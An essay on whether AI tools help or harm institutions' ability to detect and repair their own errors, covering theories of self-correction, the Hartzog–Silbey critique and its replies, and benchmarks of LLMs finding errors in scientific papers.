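# Can AI help institutions correct their own errors?

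## What it means for an institution to correct itself

An institution corrects itself when it uses its own procedures to find, admit, repair and learn from its errors. Scientific journals use peer review before publication and issue corrections and retractions afterwards. Newspapers print corrections. Government offices run audits and hear appeals from people who think a decision about them was wrong. Even careful people make mistakes, so an institution that handles thousands of claims or cases a year will always have some uncorrected errors.

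Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects these procedures in two ways. It can read a paper, a news story or a case file in seconds and raise a flag, meaning an unconfirmed report that something may be wrong. It also writes papers and stories and decides cases, and it gets some of them wrong. Whether an institution ends up with fewer errors or more depends on how many errors AI flags, how many it introduces, and what staff do with the flags.

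### The chain

An institution corrects itself in five steps. Someone detects an error and reports it to a person or body with the power to act. That person or body judges whether the report is right. If it is, the institution repairs the error and then removes its cause.

Three invented cases show the whole chain. A reader of a psychology journal recomputes a statistical test and gets a different result from the printed one. She writes to the editor, a statistician confirms the error, and the journal publishes a correction and starts recomputing the tests in every manuscript it accepts. At a newspaper, a subscriber points out that a story gave a budget deficit in millions when it should have been billions. An editor checks the treasury's document, corrects the story with a note, and tells reporters to attach a source for every figure. At a benefits office, a claimant sees that the office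 has counted a one-off payment as monthly income. He asks for a review, a second caseworker agrees with him, and the office pays what it owes and redesigns the form, which had led claimants to enter lump sums as monthly income. A thorough office would also check the other claims made on the old form.

In practice, correction often stops partway. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* presents statements by 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, along with a survey across disciplines which found that such doubts were surprisingly common but rarely made public. When the doubts stay private, the person best placed to detect the error has done so, but the process stops before judgement. Judgement can fail too. *Publisher intervention in editorial decision-making* argues that a journal's written procedures are worth little if its publisher can set them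 aside midway without explanation. Journals are also slow to repair errors. *Scientific Integrity Principles and Best Practices* holds authors and journals responsible for correcting invalid papers, but concedes that they have few incentives to do so and risk embarrassment or a defamation claim, which helps explain the delay.

### Correcting errors and being right

An institution can correct itself well and still often be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of democracy on that distinction. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, whereas political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. His answer was dismissal by majority vote. He did not claim that voters are usually right, but favored the vote because it lets them reverse a bad choice.

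Popper also thought that somebody has to be responsible for an error. He argued that coalitions under proportional representation blur responsibility: a party can lose 5 or 10 per cent of its votes and stay in government, and nobody treats the result as a verdict. A party that loses outright in a two-party system has to ask what it did wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that American voters regularly divide control between the president and Congress, and then they cannot easily tell whom to blame either. This objection weakens Popper's case for two parties more than his point about responsibility, since an error that is nobody's responsibility in particular is still hard to report and harder to fix.

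According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper advised piecemeal reform, which means changing one institution at a time to address a concrete problem such as unemployment, then watching the effects and adjusting. The reason is that when a government changes everything at once, no one can tell which change caused which result. Popper thought that governments that attempt this also tend to silence critics, and so lose the people who would have told them what was going wrong.

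### Whose correction it is

According to Johnson's (2025) *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, self-correcting mechanisms are the central idea of the historian's 2024 book. In a Big Think talk, *Institutions' Role in Governing AI*, Harari defines such a mechanism as one that lets an entity identify and correct its own mistakes without relying on its environment. His examples include a child learning to walk and a country that holds elections. Kirkus Reviews reports that the book praises the American constitution for allowing amendments and contrasts it with holy books that believers consider infallible. In Harari's broader classification, as summarized in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, science and democracy largely correct themselves, while religion often does not and totalitarian government largely does not. His remedy for the age of AI is "the hard and rather mundane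 work of building institutions with strong self-correcting mechanisms".

The condition about the environment excludes many repairs that look like self-correction. If a benefits office repays claimants because a court ordered it to, the office has made a repair, but the court judged that there was an error, and a claimant's lawyer probably detected it. Saying that "the system corrected itself" means little, however, unless one knows which system is meant. The court is outside the benefits office, but the state runs both, so the same ruling is self-correction by the state. Elections are similarly a country's own procedure, even though the losing party experiences them as an unwelcome intervention from outside. It is most useful to treat the system as the body that made the error, together with the review and appeal procedures it runs. Outsiders can force that body to make a repair, but they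 cannot replace its own procedures in case after case.

### Fixing the mistake and fixing the rule

In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, the organisational theorists Argyris and Schön define an error as an outcome that does not match what people expected, and distinguish two ways of responding to one. In single-loop learning, an organisation changes its methods or assumptions but keeps its goals and standards, as when engineers adjust a production line after inspectors find a defective product. In double-loop learning, the organisation changes its goals and standards too. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains the difference with a thermostat. Turning on the heat to keep a room at 68 degrees is single-loop learning, while asking whether 68 is the right setting is double-loop learning.

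Argyris and Schön's longer example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division in order to grow. The division succeeds, but its inventions require the firm to make consumer products, take on unfamiliar marketing and work with much shorter product cycles. This conflicts with managers' desire for predictability, and a more efficient research division would only worsen the conflict. The managers have to ask why they wanted growth, and which kinds of predictability they need and why. If the chief executive simply overrules the managers who resist the changes, the dispute ends without anyone learning from it.

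When the benefits office pays one claimant's arrears, it repairs a mistake. When it redesigns the form, it removes a cause of the mistake but still hasn't questioned the rule behind the form. The second loop begins only when the office asks whether it should count a lump sum as income at all.

Organisations also change a great deal without correcting anything. Argyris describes the top managers of a large newspaper who treated one another as rivals. They believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them get technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new financial system. The managers who had most opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that it had become more difficult to deal with. This is a single case, told by the consultant who predicted the outcome, so it doesn't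 show how common the pattern is. It is still plausible that a new system fixes the easy errors and makes the hard ones harder to see.

Argyris and Schön describe a related failure called superstitious learning, a term they borrow from the organisation scholar James March. Managers introduce a policy, profits rise, and the managers credit the policy when market conditions caused the rise. An office that buys an error-checking tool in the same month that its caseload falls could easily credit the tool for a drop in errors caused by the lighter caseload.

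### Doubts about science

Science is the standard example of a self-correcting institution, and the classic explanation comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four norms that bind scientists. One, organised scepticism, requires them to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by logic and evidence. Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science because scientists work under "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts", who can test what they publish, so they gain little by cheating. He saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people.

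Much then depends on whether the scrutiny takes place. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity*, a study of how the journals *Science* and *Nature* have discussed research integrity, finds both confidence and hedging in their early 1980s discussions. In 1983, *Nature* expected the scientific process to expose fraud "in the long run", but acknowledged that this "certainly does not apply to the short run".

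Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, found very little scrutiny of published research in psychology. He cited a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900, in which about 1 per cent of papers were replications, meaning attempts to repeat an earlier study. Only 18 per cent of the replications included a direct repetition of the original study, and fewer than half were carried out by entirely different investigators.

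Ioannidis built on an estimate by the psychologists Pashler and Harris of how many positive findings are false. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Studies with 35 per cent power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, detect 35 of the true ones. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, 45 of the 900 false ones also test positive. So 45 of the 80 positive findings, or 56 per cent, are false. Since hardly anyone replicates studies, Ioannidis estimated that about 53 per cent of claimed discoveries are false and unchallenged, and that 1 per cent or less are false but have since been corrected by replication.

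He called the 53 per cent indicative and thought that anything from 30 to 95 per cent was possible. The figure depends mostly on the assumption that one hypothesis in ten is true. If half were true, the same calculation would give 12.5 per cent false findings, before allowing for bias. There is stronger evidence that few people were trying to replicate findings, however many of them were false.

Ioannidis also rejected the argument that science must be correcting itself because technology plainly advances. He defined credibility as the proportion of results that are correct, so even as successes accumulate, credibility falls if wrong results multiply faster than correct ones.

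Vazire and Holcombe (2021) argue that a field should be called self-correcting only if it has robust mechanisms for transparency and critical appraisal that others can verify. They judged that psychology and biomedicine fall far short, especially on appraisal. In *Lessons from Psychology's Replication Crisis*, Vazire connects this to Merton's norm, arguing that openness makes checking possible but people still have to do it.

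Psychology has changed since Ioannidis wrote. Vazire and Nosek (2023), looking back on a decade of reform in *Introduction to Special Topic "Is Psychology Self-Correcting?"*, cite a comparison of social psychology journals' websites by Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier. The share of journals that explicitly welcomed replications rose from 12 per cent in 2015 to 25 per cent in 2022. Correction in science seems to depend on whether anyone has a reason to do it, and those reasons can change, though slowly.

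### Kinds of AI, and how to measure a checker

People use the word AI for several kinds of software. Rule-based automation applies rules that people wrote in advance, as the program statcheck does when it recomputes statistical results in psychology papers. A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a benefits claim contains a mistake. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that chatbots run on, is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write language.

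All three are appealing partly because they cost little. Replication may be the gold standard for correcting an empirical result, but *Correction notices in psychology* points out that it can take a lot of time and money and can itself be flawed. A program can check reported numbers at almost no cost.

Recall and precision measure how well a checker works, whether it is a person or a program. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Uptake measures the institution's response, as the share of detected errors that it confirms and repairs. Suppose ten of 100 articles contain a serious error, and a program raises 16 flags, eight of them correct. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 50 per cent. If the editors confirm and repair two of the eight errors it found, uptake is 25 per cent and eight of the original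 ten errors remain in print.

Precision depends on the material as well as on the checker. If the same program checks 1,000 articles and only ten contain errors, it will again find about eight of them, but at the same rate of false alarms it will also flag about 88 sound articles. Precision drops to about 8 per cent. An editor then has to check about 12 flags for each real error, and after a month of that may well start to skim.

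### The error stock

A simple calculation relates these quantities. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the works cited above. An institution's error stock, *S*, is the number of uncorrected errors in its output at a given time. Each year the institution adds *n* new errors, and each existing error has a chance *c* of being fixed. That chance is roughly detection (the chance that someone finds the error that year) times uptake (the chance that the institution then repairs it). Next year's stock is therefore *S* + *n* − *cS*. The stock stops changing when repairs equal additions (*cS* = *n*), so it settles at *n*/*c*.

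| Situation | New errors a year (*n*) | Detection | Uptake | Chance of a fix (*c*) | Error stock (*n*/*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Detection improves | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 | about 5,700 |
| New errors triple | 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 | about 17,100 |
| Uptake falls | 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | about 42,900 |

At the starting point, checkers find a fifth of the standing errors each year and the institution repairs a quarter of those, so an error lasts 20 years on average. An AI checker then raises the share found each year to 70 percent, and the number of standing errors falls by more than two thirds. Next, staff and contributors start to produce work with AI, new errors triple, and most of the gain disappears. Finally, the people who judge what the checker flags fall behind, and only a tenth of the detected errors are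 repaired. The number of standing errors ends at more than twice its original level, even though the checker still finds 70 percent of them each year.

An institution can take a long time to reach these steady levels. Half of the gap between the present stock and its eventual level closes in about 13.5 years when *c* is 0.05, and in less than four years when *c* is 0.175.

Better detection can help only up to a limit, because a checker can at most find every error. With uptake at 0.25, a perfect checker would raise *c* to 0.25, five times the starting value. If new errors grew more than fivefold, better detection alone could not hold the stock at 20,000. Removing the causes of errors has no such limit, because it lowers *n* directly. Halving the new errors at the starting point would make the stock settle at 10,000 with no extra checking.

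The weakest assumption is that *c* stays constant as the workload grows. At the starting point, the institution repairs 1,000 errors a year, 5 per cent of its stock of 20,000. If its staff cannot repair more than that, tripling the new errors makes the stock grow by 2,000 every year without levelling off, however good the checker is. The stock also never levels off if *c* falls to zero, which is the extreme case of lock-in, where an error persists because the means of revising it have gone.

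The calculation also treats a misprinted date and a wrongly stopped pension as equal. It ignores mistaken corrections, such as what Ioannidis calls false nonreplication, where a faulty repeat study discredits a sound finding. And it counts the number of errors, though their share of the institution's output may matter too. If output triples along with errors, a record with 17,100 errors may be more reliable than before, but this doesn't help a claimant whose case was decided wrongly.

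One therefore needs to know whether a given use of AI in an institution increases corrections faster than it increases new errors.

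## The argument that AI destroys institutions, and its critics

The calculation of the error stock assumes that the people who judge flags stay as good at it. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, doubt that they will. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (*UC Law Journal*, 2026), they argue that AI weakens the people and relationships through which an institution revises itself, even when the AI's output is correct. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean mainly the law, universities, the press and democratic life.

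In this argument, "institution" has its sociological meaning, the set of shared norms and values that guides a field such as medicine or journalism. An organisation is a body with staff, roles and a budget that puts those norms into practice. A newspaper is an organisation, while the expectation that newspapers check facts and print corrections belongs to the institution of journalism. The difference matters for self-correction because a newspaper can keep its corrections policy after its editors have stopped caring about it.

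Their argument has four steps:

1. Institutions survive by adapting to new circumstances while people continue to accept their roles and rules as legitimate.
2. To adapt in this way, they need expertise, points at which people reflect and disagree, and ties between the people who work in them.
3. AI systems, used as their makers intend, erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people.
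4. Institutions that use AI therefore become rigid, lose legitimacy and eventually fail.

The dispute is about AI's design, since few people would deny that institutions need experts, argument and trust. Hartzog and Silbey reject the view that AI is a neutral tool which officials can use well or badly. They borrow the idea of an affordance from psychology and design, where it means a property of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others. AI makes fluent, confident answers easy to get, so it encourages people to hand over tasks and skip checks. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the point that in most instances the damage comes from AI working exactly as intended.

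The article makes this claim in a strong and a weaker form. In the strong form, Hartzog and Silbey write that AI will do substantial harm to institutions "even in its most optimal deployments". The weaker form, in their conclusion, is about AI that organisations embrace fully and without care. They also want to ban particular tools that do more harm than good, such as facial recognition surveillance, which implies that some tools do not. A single well-run counterexample would refute the strong claim but not the weaker one.

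The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would narrow the argument differently. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he praises the article but wants "generative" in its title, because he thinks the argument applies to current approaches and not to every conceivable AI. The revised abstract does use the phrase "current AI systems". But Hartzog and Silbey's argument also covers predictive models and automated content moderation, which Marcus's title would exclude.

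### Do people lose their skills?

Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses whether AI is right or wrong. When it is right, staff get less practice, and the organisation loses the know-how that one employee passes on to the next. When it is wrong, staff have to find and repair its mistakes, or the mistakes spread. But whether the institution loses overall depends on the size of these effects. An office that saves 1,000 hours and spends 100 on repairs has gained, unless the skills it loses are worth more than the 900 hours left over.

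The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without the tool. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined unaided, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

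The study compares two periods, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. This is a real worry because, when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had fallen by more than the tool could make up, or something else was lowering detection. The study also can't show whether the skill comes back with practice. It gives hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse.

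A randomised experiment offers firmer evidence, though it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, then 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They scored 127 per cent higher than the control group during practice, and the harm to exam scores largely disappeared.

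This result supports Hartzog and Silbey on the ordinary chatbot but counts against them on AI in general, because changing the software removed most of the damage. They could reply that schools and employers will buy whichever version gets the work done fastest. If so, the buyers' incentives explain the harm better than the technology does.

Hartzog and Silbey rely on a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But self-reports of effort can't show that people have lost an ability, and thinking less about a routine email may be sensible.

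An institution that wants to correct itself needs skilled staff most when it judges whether something is an error. A journal's statistician who leaves the recomputing of tests to a program may gradually lose the ability to tell its correct flags from its false ones. Nobody would notice at first, because the program would go on raising flags as before. Junior staff may also miss out on training. If a benefits office gives all its routine reviews to software, its junior caseworkers lose the cases that would have taught them to handle hard ones. The office could have staff decide a sample of cases unaided and compare the results from year to year, though this would take up some of the time that the software saves.

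### AI, or the removal of review?

Hartzog and Silbey say a decision is short-circuited when people lose the chance to reflect on a rule, dispute it or decide that it shouldn't apply. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 in back taxes. The taxpayer objects and learns that a new AI system produced the figure, that nobody knows exactly how, and that the tax office assumes the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. They consider this an arbitrary use of power, because the office can't explain its decision and no one can tell whether it would treat a similar person the same way.

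A tax bill is arbitrary when the office bases it on an AI system's output and refuses to check it, but the harm comes from that refusal rather than from the AI. A clerk using a secret formula would wrong the taxpayer in the same way. If the office instead treated the output as a reason to have an auditor check the records and explain the bill, the taxpayer would have something to contest.

Hartzog and Silbey also cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to pass on a computerised warning of American missiles. The warning turned out to be a system error. They take this to show that institutions need human courage, but it also shows an automated system working alongside a person who could question it.

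They do consider keeping such people in place, and describe a proposal by Schmitz and Bryson (2025) that government offices adopt AI only if named humans stay accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and the office's legitimacy doesn't suffer. They answer that such safeguards erode when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. There is some support for this in automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should overrule it, and in government systems that have falsely accused people of fraud. But this is a prediction about how organisations behave under pressure. If it is right, a legal duty to review decisions, with funding for reviewers, would address the cause.

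A better argument for blaming the technology appears in a footnote to the article, which credits the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the idea that AI moves human judgement rather than replacing it. People make decisions when they design the system instead of in each case, and the people deciding know about code rather than, for example, healthcare. An appeals officer can then reverse one refusal but may have no way to question the threshold that produced it, which is the distinction Argyris and Schön draw between correcting an error and questioning the rule behind it.

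### Isolation

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. A worker who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague has one fewer conversation with a coworker, and because chatbots tend to flatter their users, the worker also gets less practice at handling disagreement. Over time, they say, colleagues lose the trust they need to disagree in good faith.

This charge has the thinnest evidence, although the law professor Paul Horwitz calls it probably the most indisputable in his review of the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work they like. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey by Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) about "workslop", AI-made work so poor that it creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who received some, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative, 50 per cent as less capable and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. People might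 think just as badly of a colleague who wrote something equally poor without AI. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which half of the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Neither finding is about whether an organisation became worse at admitting or repairing its errors.

Their account of civic life comes largely from the political scientist Robert Putnam, who dated the start of the decline in American community ties to the 1960s. AI could speed up that decline but cannot have started it. People plausibly report mistakes more readily to colleagues they know and trust, but they were avoiding such conversations long before AI. The newspaper managers whom Argyris advised, for example, installed a financial system instead of discussing their rivalry.

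### Relative to what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply in January 2026. According to the abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI-using institutions with. They seem to have in mind courts that always hold power to account and newspapers that always act as watchdogs. Real courts and newspapers often fail, so the fair comparison is with institutions as they now operate. Horwitz reports Perlman's example that a chatbot's legal advice may look poor beside a competent lawyer's, but for the many people who cannot get a lawyer, the alternative is no advice.

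The same reasoning applies to checking for errors. Ioannidis pointed out that psychologists rarely repeated published studies. In such a field, the alternative to an imperfect AI checker is usually no check at all.

Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", and they say in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. They claim that adding AI makes an institution worse than it would otherwise have been, however good or bad it was to begin with. That is a proper baseline, but testing the claim requires comparisons between similar organisations with and without AI, and the article offers hardly any.

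Hartzog and Silbey can also say that Perlman measures the wrong thing. A court that decides badly but can still revise its rules may be better off than one that decides well but can no longer revise them. Perlman could be right about the first years of using AI, and Hartzog and Silbey about the later ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that an office catches 40 of every 100 errors and an AI checker raises this to 60. If staff skills then fade and the office catches five fewer each year, it will do better than it did without AI for four years and worse after that. No one has measured such a decline over several years in a journal, newsroom or government office.

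Horwitz thinks the disagreement reflects two attitudes to risk. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with different uses of AI judged separately. Hartzog and Silbey's position makes more sense as precaution, because they regard the possible loss as catastrophic and irreversible. To justify that precaution, they need to show that the damage would be hard to undo.

Horwitz also doubts that AI started the decline of institutions. He cites the *New York Times* in 2020, when, in his view, the publisher gave in to reporters who had no authority over the opinion pages. He thinks respect for roles and hierarchy was already weak, and he expects AI to weaken it faster.

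### Why bureaucracy and its politics remain

Hartzog and Silbey fear that AI will hollow out public administration, and some enthusiasts hope that it will. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi predict that bureaucracy will survive and that officials who use LLMs will be harder to control than either side expects.

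They argue mainly against the idea that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, could carry out a leader's orders without the distortions that arise as instructions pass down the ranks. Orders conflict. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Software can look for the most efficient way to reach a specified goal, but no calculation determines how much relief is worth how much stimulus. Somebody has to choose, and other people will object. Officials at every level also revise their goals as they learn what works and adjust to one another, often without any instruction from the top.

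Farrell and Shalizi describe both bureaucratic statistics and AI models as coarse-grainings, simplified summaries that keep some details and discard the rest. They give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed in just enough good grain to lift poorer grain into a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how they were being robbed through a technical-looking system. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar grievances, because even experts often can't tell which details a model has dropped. People who can't say what went wrong will find it hard to report an error, which is the first step in self-correction.

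Farrell and Shalizi also identify a weakness in the technology itself. Developers train statistical models to perform well on average, which makes them perform worse in rare situations. Farrell and Shalizi quote Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) on how a caseworker who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with high confidence. A right to review helps less here than in the tax example, because the system may not flag the case as unusual and nobody may think to send it to a reviewer.

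Farrell and Shalizi see benefits too. LLMs can bring together records scattered across an organisation, so officials could notice a pattern that no single field office would see. But officials will adapt to being watched. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on growth figures learned to manipulate the statistics, and if their superiors turn to LLM-written reports, the officials can try to influence the documents the LLM reads.

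This focus on politics weakens one of Hartzog and Silbey's main examples. They call the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's programme for cutting and automating the federal government, a textbook case of how AI rots institutions. Farrell and Shalizi agree that speculation about AI helped inspire DOGE but consider it one of many causes. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell adds that DOGE was meant to make officials answer mainly to the people at the top, whereas other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Some of the same tools might help either group, so DOGE is better evidence of its leaders' aims than of how AI's design affects an agency.

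### Stability and reform

Hartzog and Silbey draw on *AI Snake Oil*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, for the claim that predictive AI works only "if nothing else changes". But Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different lesson about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They criticise people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example. They are equally critical of people who expect superintelligence to remove every organisational obstacle.

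Drug development illustrates what Kapoor and colleagues mean. Optimists say that AI will soon cure most diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe. Their essay announces a new research organisation and its programme, so it offers little evidence that such reforms succeed.

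Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, while expert reviewers rejected the research papers that advanced AI agents produced. This suggests that institutions might first use AI for easily verified tasks, such as recomputing a published statistical test, rather than for harder-to-verify decisions, such as whether a benefits office should count a lump sum as income.

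Hartzog and Silbey call for electoral reform and local experiments as well as firm prohibitions, so they are not simply defending the status quo. One of their footnotes describes an institution that adapted well to a new technology. Commercial legal database companies had offered universities cheap access on condition that law schools train students to use their products. Universities responded by building free public databases, such as Cornell's Legal Information Institute, and helping others do the same.

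## Finding errors in published research

Recomputing a published statistical test is one of the easiest checks to automate, and psychologists were doing it with a program called statcheck years before LLMs could read a paper. Statcheck searches an article for results in psychology's standard format, which gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect). It recalculates the p-value from the first two numbers and compares it with the one in print. Suppose an article reports *t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = 0.03. The correct p-value for an ordinary two-sided test is about 0.07. The reported value is below the conventional 0.05 threshold and the correct one is above it, so the mistake could change the article's conclusion.

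The flag may still be a false alarm. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the p-value, which would make 0.03 correct. Even when the numbers are inconsistent, the program can't identify which one is the misprint. It also misses results in tables or other formats.

GRIM, a test devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, uses only a mean and a sample size to check whether the mean is possible. Suppose 30 people rate their mood on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, and the article gives their mean as 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.45 × 30 is 103.5. A total of 103 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 104 gives 3.47, so no set of 30 ratings has a mean of 3.45. Perhaps someone mistyped the mean, forgot to say that one person skipped the question, or made up the data.

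With 30 people, a mean reported to two decimal places can have only 30 of the 100 possible endings after the decimal point, so GRIM would catch about 70 per cent of means that were wrong at random. With 80 people it would catch about 20 per cent. With 100 or more it would catch none, because every ending is then possible.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm a GRIM flag. But rule-based checks find only the errors their rules cover, so neither program can detect when a study's conclusion doesn't follow from its results.

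### Reading the whole paper

LLMs can at least attempt to find errors in published papers. The simplest method is to give an LLM the whole paper in a single prompt and ask for a list of its errors. More elaborate systems divide the work. OpenAIReview, an open-source checker, goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims, so it can catch a symbol whose meaning changes between sections. Other systems use a second LLM to check the first one's flags and discard the bad ones.

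Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of those errors, 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them. Only 6.1 per cent of its flags matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 flags for each match. Results varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6 per cent of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

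Six months later, in November 2025, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors for *FLAWS* rather than collecting them. They had LLMs identify the main claims of papers from a large machine learning conference, then rewrite a passage or two to undermine one claim. This produced 713 altered papers. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, had the planted error among its top ten guesses in 39.1 per cent of cases and among its top three in 19.2 per cent.

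A month later, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The checker flagged 4.7 per paper on average. The average has risen at two of the field's main conferences, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. The rise at NeurIPS also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain it.

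Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags from 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. Most of the mistakes were minor, but they judged 86 might affect a paper's results or seriously mislead a reader. They had chosen papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantial, so precision could differ for other papers. The trend is also based on unconfirmed flags, and changes in how people write AI papers could have raised the number of false alarms.

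These results cast doubt on SPOT's precision figure. Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list of 91 errors as false, because they thought a model was highly unlikely to find a real error they had not listed. If published papers commonly contain several mistakes, some of the o3 flags they counted as false were probably correct.

By mid-2026 the scores on planted errors were much higher. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The best combination of review system and model they tried, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6 per cent of the errors. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8 per cent, so most of the ability came from the model. The combination found 85 per cent of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47 per cent of small edits to formulas,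 such as a flipped sign.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found almost the same figure in psychology. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, and the best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Another commercial tool caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper. Together, the systems caught 93.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (filing a study plan before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing details. Omissions are harder to spot than false sentences, which usually conflict with something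 else in the paper. A checklist of required statements might catch omissions better than an LLM.

The tests differ too much to treat these scores as a climb from 21 to 71 per cent in about a year. Litvak's own test allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.4 caught between 56 and 60 errors in March 2026, depending on its settings, and GPT-5.5 caught between 66 and 71 in June. Over the same months, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Opus caught 52 errors, down from 59 for the older one, although Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

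### Planted and natural errors

A checker that finds 70 per cent of planted errors may find a different share of the errors in published papers, because whoever plants an error decides how hard it is to find. The models found Litvak's first set so easily that Litvak had to write subtler ones. Xi and colleagues had models write the errors, then discarded any that the same model rated too easy or could find again. Only 7 per cent of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters, so the 39.1 per cent is a score on deliberately hard cases.

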